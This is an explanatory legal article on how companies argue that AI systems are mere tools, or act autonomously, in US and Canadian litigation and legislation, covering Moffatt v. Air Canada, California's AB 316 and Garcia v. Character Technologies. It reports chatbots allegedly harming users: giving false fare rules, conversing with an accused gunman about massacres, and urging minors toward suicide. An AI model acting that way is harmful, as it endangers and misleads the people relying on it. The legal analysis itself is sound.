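# The tool defense in litigation and lobbying over harms caused by AI systems

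## What does it mean to defend an AI system as a mere tool?

The tool defense is the argument that an AI system is a mere instrument, so responsibility for harm lies with the person who used it and not with its maker or supplier. More than one party may be responsible when an AI system contributes to harm. The developer is the company that builds or trains the system, the deployer is the company or public body that uses it in its own business or offers it to customers, and the user is the person who types the instructions. Companies make the tool defense in court papers, in press statements and before lawmakers. No statute or court rule goes by that name. The phrase covers several ordinary legal arguments about fault, cause and control, which need different facts to succeed.

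### Three forms of the argument

In the misuse form, the company says that a user committed the harmful act, often a crime, and merely happened to have the system available. OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, made this argument in May 2026, when the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued it. The complaint alleges that the accused gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, talked at length with ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and earlier massacres. According to Deseret News' *Is ChatGPT complicit in murder?* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson answered that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes.

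In the conduit form, the company says that the system only passed on words or facts that came from somebody else. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its statement, saying that ChatGPT "provided factual responses to questions" with information available across public sources on the internet (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). This uses the idea loosely, since the model composed the answers itself and only the underlying facts were public. A stricter version rests on Section 230, the 1996 US statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided.

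In the advice-only form of the defense, the company says that a human made the decision and the system merely informed it. Patients have sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that a prediction program called naviHealth Predict played a part in coverage denials. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, as saying, "The tool is used as a guide." The spokesperson said coverage decisions are based on the criteria of the federal Medicare agency and the terms of the patient's plan.

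Both companies were speaking to reporters. In court, OpenAI would have to address what ChatGPT wrote, and UnitedHealth would have to address how its staff used the predictions.

### The opposite argument: the system acted by itself

The autonomy defense is the opposite of the tool defense. The company argues that the AI system acted on its own, so no person or company is responsible. Air Canada made a similar argument about a chatbot on its website and lost before a Canadian tribunal in 2024.

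If an AI system's independence excused every person and company behind it, the victim would bear the whole loss. Tort law, which makes wrongdoers compensate the people they injure, still treats AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares them to dogs, which can injure people but cannot bear legal responsibility. Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not offer the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defense (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The statute leaves open how a court should divide responsibility among developer, deployer and user.

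A defendant cannot easily argue both that the user did it and that the system acted alone. US procedure formally allows inconsistent defenses, at least early in a case, but the evidence for one tends to undermine the other. If the logs show a user dictating each step, the system did not act alone, and if they show the system choosing its own steps, it becomes hard to say that the user did it. Yao calls a system a "pure tool" only when a person controls it step by step, as with a calculator, a text editor or a search query. The other extreme is "autonomous drift", in which a system changes its own intermediate goals without checking with anyone. Yao would then release the user and hold the developer liable for a defective design. Courts do not have to follow this proposal, but it shows that by stressing how independently its system behaved, a developer may clear its customer and help the plaintiff's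 case against the developer.

### Holders and makers of instruments

Even if a court agrees that an AI system is a tool, the case is not over, because the law has rules for tools. A carpenter who swings a hammer carelessly is liable for the injury, and the manufacturer is liable if the head flies off a badly made handle. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) lists some of the products over which US courts developed makers' liability: a wooden car wheel in 1916, an exploding Coca-Cola bottle in 1944, and a circular saw, which nobody doubted was a tool, in 1983. The maker's defense depends on a further claim, that the tool was sound and somebody else used it badly.

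Makers and sellers of ordinary goods often avoid liability by arguing that they are not responsible for how others use them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold valid licences. In another example, from 1998, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer manufacturer after a third party had turned the fertilizer into a weapon, because the plaintiff could not show that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties a stranger's crypto wallet, arguing that the developer should not be liable simply because releasing the model made the theft possible. But Ramakrishnan also calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be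 liable for misuse they could foresee.

The developer gains most from calling an AI system a tool, because every other party is closer to the harm. When a developer sells to businesses, the "user" it blames is usually the deployer. A developer can also say that it supplied only a component. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and then misdiagnoses a patient. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless it had some reason to suspect the university of carelessness.

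The defense is more awkward for a deployer, because in relation to its own customers the deployer is the one using the tool. It generally cannot avoid liability by blaming its staff, since employers are generally liable for what employees do at work. The advice-only form of the defense gives a deployer narrower help by moving the dispute from the software to the employee's decision, which may have been lawful and careful. The deployer can also argue that the tool was defective and bring a claim against the developer.

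How useful the "tool" label is also depends on how much the system does unprompted. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) likens traditional generative AI to a word processor or spreadsheet, where the user directs the work and is responsible for the result. With fully autonomous systems, the question becomes what the manufacturer could foresee.

### The tort law behind the argument

Most of these disputes begin with negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care where care was due. The plaintiff has to prove four things:

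- duty: the law required the defendant to take care towards people in the plaintiff's position;
- breach: the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been;
- causation: the breach brought about the harm;
- damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Defendants who use the misuse form usually contest duty or causation. Ramakrishnan points out that causation also requires proof about the carelessness itself. If a developer was careless because it tested a model too little, the plaintiff must show that more testing would have prevented the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will be very hard to prove because AI models are opaque, and he therefore favours strict liability, under which the defendant pays without proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the burden in comparable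 cases. For example, they may presume that a plaintiff would have heeded a proper warning if the manufacturer had given one.

Strict liability matters here mainly through product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products. There are three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a single unit, such as a crack in one bottle. This will be rare in software, where copies are normally identical. A design defect is a danger in every copy that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or that ordinary users would not expect. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate notice of a risk.

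Strict liability is in some respects less strict than its name suggests. The usual test for a design defect weighs risk against usefulness, and Ramakrishnan notes that this test and the one for warnings come close to negligence. Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Even where it is, plaintiffs must prove injury, causation and a feasible alternative design. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side, presents these requirements as limits on such suits.

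Three more rules decide how far a company can shift blame to a user. One concerns foreseeable misuse, which is use that goes against the maker's instructions but that the maker should have expected and guarded against. For example, people stand on chairs, so a chair maker has to allow for it. A developer must therefore do more than show that the user breached its terms of use.

Another defense is superseding cause, a later act by someone else that the law treats as ending the first party's responsibility. In AI cases, the obvious example is a jailbreak, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026) would let this defense succeed in some, but not all, cases where the user deliberately bypassed robust and reasonable protections. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would make the developer prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly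 also that the safeguards were sufficient. Otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then use the resulting jailbreaks as a defense.

Finally, comparative fault divides damages among the parties according to their share of the blame. The Justice Speakers Institute, which publishes commentary on law and the courts, describes an AI case in which a developer fails to warn, a deployer fails to supervise, and a user relies on the system unreasonably, so each bears a share. Defendants who use the tool defense want the jury to place all the blame on one party, but under comparative fault it does not have to.

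### What each stage of a lawsuit decides

An early ruling can mean much less than it appears to. A motion to dismiss is an early request to end the case. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues without either side having proved anything. Hilbert, for example, writes that a company was "held liable" in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, but the 2024 ruling only refused to dismiss part of the claim.

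Discovery follows, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Plaintiffs in AI cases may then see logs and internal test results for the first time. Becker's reports that the judge in the UnitedHealth case refused the company's request to split discovery into phases, partly because of the delay this would cause.

Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to decide. If the tool defense wins at this stage, the court has considered the evidence, so the ruling is a stronger precedent for other companies than a dismissal based on the complaint alone, at least on the facts.

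A verdict is the jury's finding after trial on fault and damages. It settles the matter between the parties, subject to the judge's review and any appeal, but does not bind other juries. A settlement is an agreement to end the case, commonly with no admission of fault, and it does not decide any question of law. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, got past a motion to dismiss in 2025. As Ramakrishnan records, news came in January 2026 that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no jury will decide in any of the five whether a chatbot caused a death.

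### An example: the cancelled orders

An online retailer sells kitchen equipment to restaurants. Its support agent, a program that answers messages and can change orders, runs on another company's model. Over one weekend the agent wrongly cancels 200 orders. The restaurants have to buy elsewhere in a hurry and pay an average of $250 more per order, or $50,000 in all.

Who pays depends on which argument a court accepts, and each argument needs its own version of the facts.

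| Argument | Facts it needs | Who bears the $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, from the developer | The retailer ignored instructions to require confirmation before a cancellation | The retailer |
| Misuse, from the retailer | An outsider posing as staff tricked the agent, despite sound safeguards | The outsider, or the restaurants if nobody can find the outsider |
| Conduit, from the developer | The retailer's own stock file wrongly listed the goods as discontinued | The retailer |
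| Advice only, from the developer | The agent flagged the orders and an employee pressed "cancel" | The retailer, as employer |
| Autonomy, from either company | No person chose or approved the cancellations | The restaurants |

All three of the developer's arguments send the bill to the retailer.

The restaurants would probably start with contract law, since the retailer had promised them the goods. A negligence claim against the developer would be doubtful even without a tool defense because, as Ramakrishnan explains, negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Whether the retailer could then recover anything from the developer would depend largely on the contract between the two companies.

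Suppose, though, that a court finds a duty of care and the case goes to a jury. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the retailer, which let the agent cancel orders without confirmation and checked nothing until Monday. It puts 30% on the developer, which knew the model sometimes misread questions about delivery as cancellations and gave no warning. It puts the last 10% on the restaurants, which overlooked the cancellation e-mails. The retailer then owes $30,000 and the developer $15,000, and the restaurants bear the remaining $5,000 of their loss.

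Under joint and several liability, which some US states apply in some cases, the restaurants can collect the full $45,000 from either company, which must then recover the other's share itself. If the developer is bankrupt, the retailer therefore pays everything. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the developer's bankruptcy leaves the restaurants with $30,000, and they lose the rest.

If the developer's tool defense succeeds and the jury divides the fault between the other two in the same six-to-one proportion, the retailer pays about $42,857 and the restaurants bear about $7,143 of their own loss. The defense saves the developer $15,000, about $2,143 of which shifts to the restaurants.

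## Can a company blame the AI system itself?

Few defendants have tried the autonomy defense. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims dispute over $880. California and Utah have since barred the defense by law, and other states have gone further by declaring that an AI system cannot be a legal person.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied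 for the refund on 17 November and spent the winter exchanging e-mails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. It held that Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care to give its customer accurate information and had not done so. The airline argued that the correct rule was one click away, but the tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the standard conditions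 for its tickets, but never filed a copy of them.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and the price with a bereavement fare of $380 each way. The tribunal seems to have made an arithmetic error that left the damages $20 too low. The fares, charges and taxes it lists add up to $1,640.36 for what Moffatt paid and $969.48 for what Moffatt should have paid, a difference of $670.88.

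According to the tribunal's decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but the wording is Rivers's, and the decision does not quote the airline using it.

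Air Canada's actual argument has little to do with autonomy. Employers are generally responsible for their staff's actions, so the argument would have been just as weak if a call centre worker had given the wrong advice.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill discussed below, reprinted a BBC article that quoted a phrase from the summary as the airline's own words. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's own *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quoted the tribunal's paragraph correctly but introduced it as Air Canada's attempt to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Both analyses therefore gave California's legislators a clearer example of the autonomy defense than the case offers.

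*Moffatt* is also weak authority. A single tribunal member, Rivers, decided it on documents alone, Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and a small-claims ruling of this kind does not bind other courts. Nobody asked who had built the chatbot. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and Rivers did not need any. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether a customer read the false statement on a fixed page or in a chat window. This reasoning treats the chatbot as the deployer's instrument, which helps a customer who sues the deployer but does not address the developer's liability.

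### California's AB 316

Assembly member Maggy Krell introduced AB 316 in January 2025. The governor signed it on 13 October, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026. In her office's press release, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" and said that AI had already coaxed children into self-harm.

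The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that AI "autonomously caused the harm" to a plaintiff. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The bill as introduced covered only those who "developed or used" AI. The word "modified", added by the end of April, makes clear that the law also covers a company that retrains somebody else's model.

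The definition of AI is broad, covering any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The Assembly committee thought this would cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models, in any kind of civil action. A defendant under the section can be a hospital or an individual user as well as a developer.

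The Senate committee's analysts found no example of a defendant succeeding with the barred argument. The Assembly committee's analysts called it a "theoretical defense" that did not appear to have been used in California and would probably fail there. Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted it, but the only attempt the legislative analyses describe is by Air Canada, which was a deployer, not a developer.

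The bill's sponsors wanted to settle the question before companies could litigate it. *Request for Signature* (2025), the Children's Advocacy Institute's letter urging the governor to sign, cites the chatbot company Glimpse AI. A researcher complained to the company after its chatbot urged a user who had identified as a child to commit suicide. Glimpse declined to act, describing moderation of such talk as "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts". Glimpse was replying to the researcher, and no court has considered the argument, but it is closer to a true autonomy defense than anything in *Moffatt*.

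### The objection and the amendments

Technology companies' trade groups feared that the bill's wording would also exclude too many other defenses, but they did not defend the right to blame the AI system itself. In May 2025 TechNet, one of these groups, said the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so could create strict liability for any harm connected with AI. The Assembly committee replied that the bill removed one defense and did not change the basis of liability.

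TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then jointly raised a narrower objection. They said they understood the aim of stopping defendants from escaping liability by claiming that an AI acted autonomously, but warned that a court might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, or other parties' fault. The worry was reasonable, because a developer that cannot describe how its model behaved can hardly show that its own carelessness did not cause the injury.

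On 2 September the Senate added a clause that answers this objection almost word for word. Under it the section does not stop a defendant from presenting:

- any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability";
- other evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

The next day, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed both groups as opponents in *AB 316* (2025), based on a count from the day of the amendment. A week later, the Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition. The Assembly approved the amendments by 78 votes to 0, according to *CA AB316* (2025) on the legislative tracker LegiScan.

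The clause is awkwardly drafted. A defendant has to prove an affirmative defense, such as the plaintiff's consent to a risk, but the plaintiff usually has to prove causation and foreseeability. The meaning is still clear enough. A plaintiff in California still has to prove the whole case, and the defendant may still contest each part of it.

### Why the tool defense survives

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. A defendant using the tool defense instead blames a person, most obviously the user, and the September clause expressly allows evidence of another person's fault.

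The bill also rests on the same view of AI as the tool defense does. The Assembly committee wrote that AI systems "are tools used by human beings", and that the question in any lawsuit is which humans or corporations should be responsible. A developer can agree with this and still argue that its customer is responsible.

In the example where a retailer's support agent wrongly cancelled 200 orders and cost restaurants $50,000, the statute would work like this.

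| What the developer or retailer argues | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent acted by itself, so no company owes anything | Barred |
| The other company, or an outsider, misused the agent | Allowed, as evidence of another's fault |
| The goods were out of stock, so the restaurants would have had to buy elsewhere anyway | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| No careful company could have foreseen the cancellations | Allowed on its face, but close to the barred argument |

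Litigation seems most likely over the last row. In the spring, the Assembly's Judiciary Committee wrote in an analysis, which the Privacy Committee quoted, that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably" and that the bill sought to rule out this argument. The September amendments then explicitly protected evidence on foreseeability. A judge could reconcile the two by letting a developer show what its tests found and what comparable systems had done, while refusing to let it argue that nobody can be at fault because autonomous systems are unpredictable by nature, though the statute does not spell out this distinction.

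No ruling applying section 1714.46 has become publicly known in its first eleven months, though trial court orders often go unreported. Legislators received conflicting predictions about its effects. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that removing a defense might help plaintiffs win and encourage more suits, which would cost about $10,500 for each eight-hour court day. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted fewer motions and earlier settlements. If the defense never worked, neither effect should be large.

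The law also does not guarantee that anybody pays damages. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, said the bill did not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. If the restaurants sue for negligence and cannot show that either company was careless, they lose, with or without AB 316.

### Utah's rule for consumer protection

Utah acted first, with a rule that took effect on 1 May 2024. Under the rule, a business accused of breaking a consumer-protection statute cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act, or was used to further the violation. The legislature re-enacted the rule in 2025 through *S.B. 226*, and it is now section 13-77-102 of the *Utah Code*.

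Air Canada's argument would not have helped it under such a rule. If a Utah retailer's chatbot invents a discount, the state's consumer-protection division treats the offer as the retailer's own. But Utah's rule is much narrower than California's, because it covers only generative AI and only the statutes that the division enforces. A family suing over a death could not rely on it in an ordinary negligence claim.

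Utah has since extended the idea to other areas of law. Under *S.B. 256*, which the legislature passed in 2026, a defendant in a libel or slander case cannot use as a defense that generative AI created the statement. Under a section of the state's criminal code, *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a person who commits an offense with the help of such a system may still be guilty of it.

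### Bills that declare AI systems non-persons

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have considered or passed laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Some of these measures had little to do with AI. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri took a list of eleven excluded categories from Utah's law. Washington's bill also ruled out legal status for weather and astronomical objects, and its sponsor was reacting to a local vote that gave a river rights.

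Other sponsors were concerned about liability. Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", and gave self-driving cars as an example (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). The Oklahoma House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. It then stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

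Tennessee passed its bill in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's tracker page *HB 849* (2025), the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, software or any type of machine. This means nobody can sue a chatbot in Tennessee, though nobody was doing so. The law does not address a company that admits its system is only an object but denies having been careless with it.

The bills in Ohio and Missouri also specify who should pay. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary (Strohacker, 2025), Ohio's House Bill 469 would make the user or owner responsible for any harm an AI system causes, whether the system is "used as intended or misused". The developer or manufacturer could be liable for a defect, in line with ordinary product liability. But misuse or deliberate wrongdoing by the user or owner would not make the developer liable without proof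 of negligence or a design defect.

The bill would write the tool defense into law. This would change little for developers, since a plaintiff already has to prove negligence or a defect, but it could change a great deal for users, because the bill appears to make them liable for harm even when they were careful. Developers might also be less protected than they seem, because the bill's definition of "owner" includes a company that creates, controls or operates an AI system. A company that runs its own chatbot for the public could therefore be both the protected developer and the responsible owner.

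Missouri's version, summarised in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, dropped "owner" and placed responsibility on the deployer or user who directed or employed the AI. It would have voided any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system, and it would have spared negligent developers and deployers punitive damages if they had followed the bill's safety standards. A committee approved the bill 10–0, and nobody spoke against it at the hearing. It died when the legislature adjourned in May 2026, according to the tracker Ungovr.

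Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in spring 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*) and will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of the year. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a proposal in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anybody from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The proposal concerns punishment, so it would not decide who compensates a victim.

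### Would legal personhood change who pays?

One argument for making AI systems legal persons is that it could help victims get compensation when no human seems to be at fault. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes a "responsibility gap", in which a highly autonomous system injures someone and cannot itself be liable, while the link to any person's conduct is weak. Legislatures already create companies as artificial persons that can hold property and be sued. They could do the same for an AI system, which would give the victim a defendant.

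The paper rejects personhood of any kind for present systems and considers company-style personhood a poor fit for later ones. It tentatively favours recognising some future, very humanlike systems as persons in the way that humans are, mainly to keep the law consistent. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reply that personhood for advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", largely because they doubt that such systems have the right kind of consciousness. Neither position would do much to help victims pay their hospital bills.

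The practical objection is that an AI system has no money of its own to pay damages. The Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that AI "doesn't carry liability insurance, doesn't have bank accounts". Suppose the law made the retailer's support agent a legal person, solely liable for its own mistakes, and the retailer had put $10,000 into its account. The restaurants would collect only $10,000 of their $50,000. The developer and the retailer would pay nothing more and would have less reason to be careful.

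If a legislature required the agent to carry $50,000 of insurance, the restaurants would recover everything. But the retailer or the developer would have to pay the premiums, and the legislature could order either of them to buy the same insurance without making the agent a legal person.

Company law has long dealt with a similar problem, in which a business puts a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes disregard the subsidiary and hold its owners liable. Ohio's bill would let plaintiffs pursue a parent company that underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. A developer can set up such a subsidiary today, whether or not the law treats its AI system as a person.

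## Is a chatbot a product, a service or speech?

Once a company accepts that its chatbot is an object and cannot itself take the blame, the next dispute is whether the law should treat it as a product, a service or speech. If it is a product, its developer can be liable for a dangerous design without proof of negligence, which the injured person generally has to prove if it is a service. If the complaint is about the chatbot's words, the US First Amendment's protection of free speech may defeat it. In the best-known ruling on the question, from May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas in its messages.

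### What the label changes

Suppose someone photographs a wild mushroom, a chatbot wrongly identifies it as edible, and the meal leads to an $80,000 hospital bill.

| If the court sees | The injured person must show | The developer wins if |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the poisoning | No reasonable alternative design would have prevented it, and the warnings were adequate |
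| A service | The developer's carelessness caused the poisoning | It took reasonable care, for example in testing |
| Protected speech | The claim falls outside the constitutional protection | The claim targets the words themselves, even if the developer was careless |

A plaintiff does not have to choose one label. Plaintiffs can sue for negligence whether or not the chatbot is a product, so a company that defeats the "product" label may still face a trial. A free-speech defense can defeat both negligence and product claims.

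The gap between products and services is also narrower than it appears in the table, because the usual design-defect test is close to negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. But its rule on design would still require proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). A separate rule would cover products that are unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse them in foreseeable ways.

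The product label can also extend liability to companies that supplied a component, and Rinkerman, a practising lawyer, adds that it may bring in the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that coordinates recalls. Plaintiffs who want the label start at some disadvantage because, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically viewed software as a service.

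### The mushroom book and the flight charts

The older rule comes from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that they could not sue the publisher under product liability, because that law covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The court feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

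The plaintiffs had cited earlier cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as products. One, from 1981, concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The figures on the pilots' chart were correct, but two drawings on it appeared to use the same scale when they did not. In *Winter* the court accepted that such charts are products, calling them "highly technical tools" and comparing them to a compass. It considered the mushroom book more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

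A chatbot can fall on both sides of this line in a single conversation. It resembles the encyclopedia when it explains how botanists classify fungi, but it resembles the chart when it labels a mushroom in a user's photograph "edible", because the user acts on that answer without studying the subject.

### The facts in *Garcia*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to apply these categories to a chatbot built for companionship. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the facts below are Garcia's allegations.

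Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two engineers left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched the Character.AI app almost a year later. Its users talk with "Characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Characters stammer, show moving dots as if somebody were typing, and often insist they are real. Until August 2024 the app was rated for children aged twelve and over.

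Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with Characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the Character playing Daenerys Targaryen that he could "come home" to her right then. He received a reply urging him to do so, and killed himself moments later.

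His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and its two founders, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

### The judge's answer on products

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Garcia replied that it had features of both a service and a product, and that the court did not have to apply one label to all of it.

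Florida's product liability law does not define "product", but its examples are physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated intangible things. They had generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, for instance when a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for the stabbing of her son. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a suit by a man who said the app had distracted a driver who then hit him. His claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed. Courts had split over social media. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023), which dealt with hundreds of suits over harm to children, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed product claims about how the platforms functioned.

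Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some were about content, including the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Others were about design:

- the app did not confirm users' ages;
- it had no adequate mechanism for reporting problems;
- users could not exclude indecent content;
- the Characters imitated human mannerisms.

She held that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app's design, but not where they concern the ideas it expresses. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

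This last step is the weakest part of the ruling. Harmful sentences in a book are only possible because somebody printed it, yet *Winter* protects the publisher. A better test would be whether the complaint would stay the same if the chatbot had said something else. The missing age check passes easily, since a child could get into the app whatever the Characters said. The mannerisms are harder to classify because making a program write "Uhm" to seem nervous is a design choice, but the output is still text.

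### Google as a component maker, and the other defenses

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Under Florida law, however, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But she found it sufficient at this stage that Garcia also alleged Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had supplied cloud computing without which the app could not have existed.

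Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies commit a wrong. Google's researchers had warned about the dangers of such models, which could show actual knowledge. Google had also tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas Twitter was not liable for an Islamic State attack because of services it offered to everybody. A developer that merely publishes a model for anyone to download would have a stronger argument than Google had.

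On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that they had never had custody or control of him, but found a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. She let the claims about warnings and deceptive practices proceed and dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She declined for now to dismiss the founders, who argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction.

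### The speech defense in *Garcia*

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. It did not claim that the chatbot itself had rights, and Judge Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person under the Bill of Rights. She allowed the company to assert its users' right, by analogy with a 1976 case in which a beer seller challenged a law on behalf of the young men who could not buy its beer.

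The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared talking with a Character to playing a video game or using social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that the company had not explained why the similarities mattered, or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas, so she asked whether the chatbot's output was expressive in the same way.

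Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett agreed that a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular view. She was less sure about a platform that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine which posts are hateful, since no human may have chosen the message. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled the second example more closely and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

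### What *Garcia* leaves open

Conway left the question of whether chatbot output is protected speech for later, when the parties would have had evidence about how the model produces its messages. She also did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google had supplied a component. Her decision applies Florida law, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

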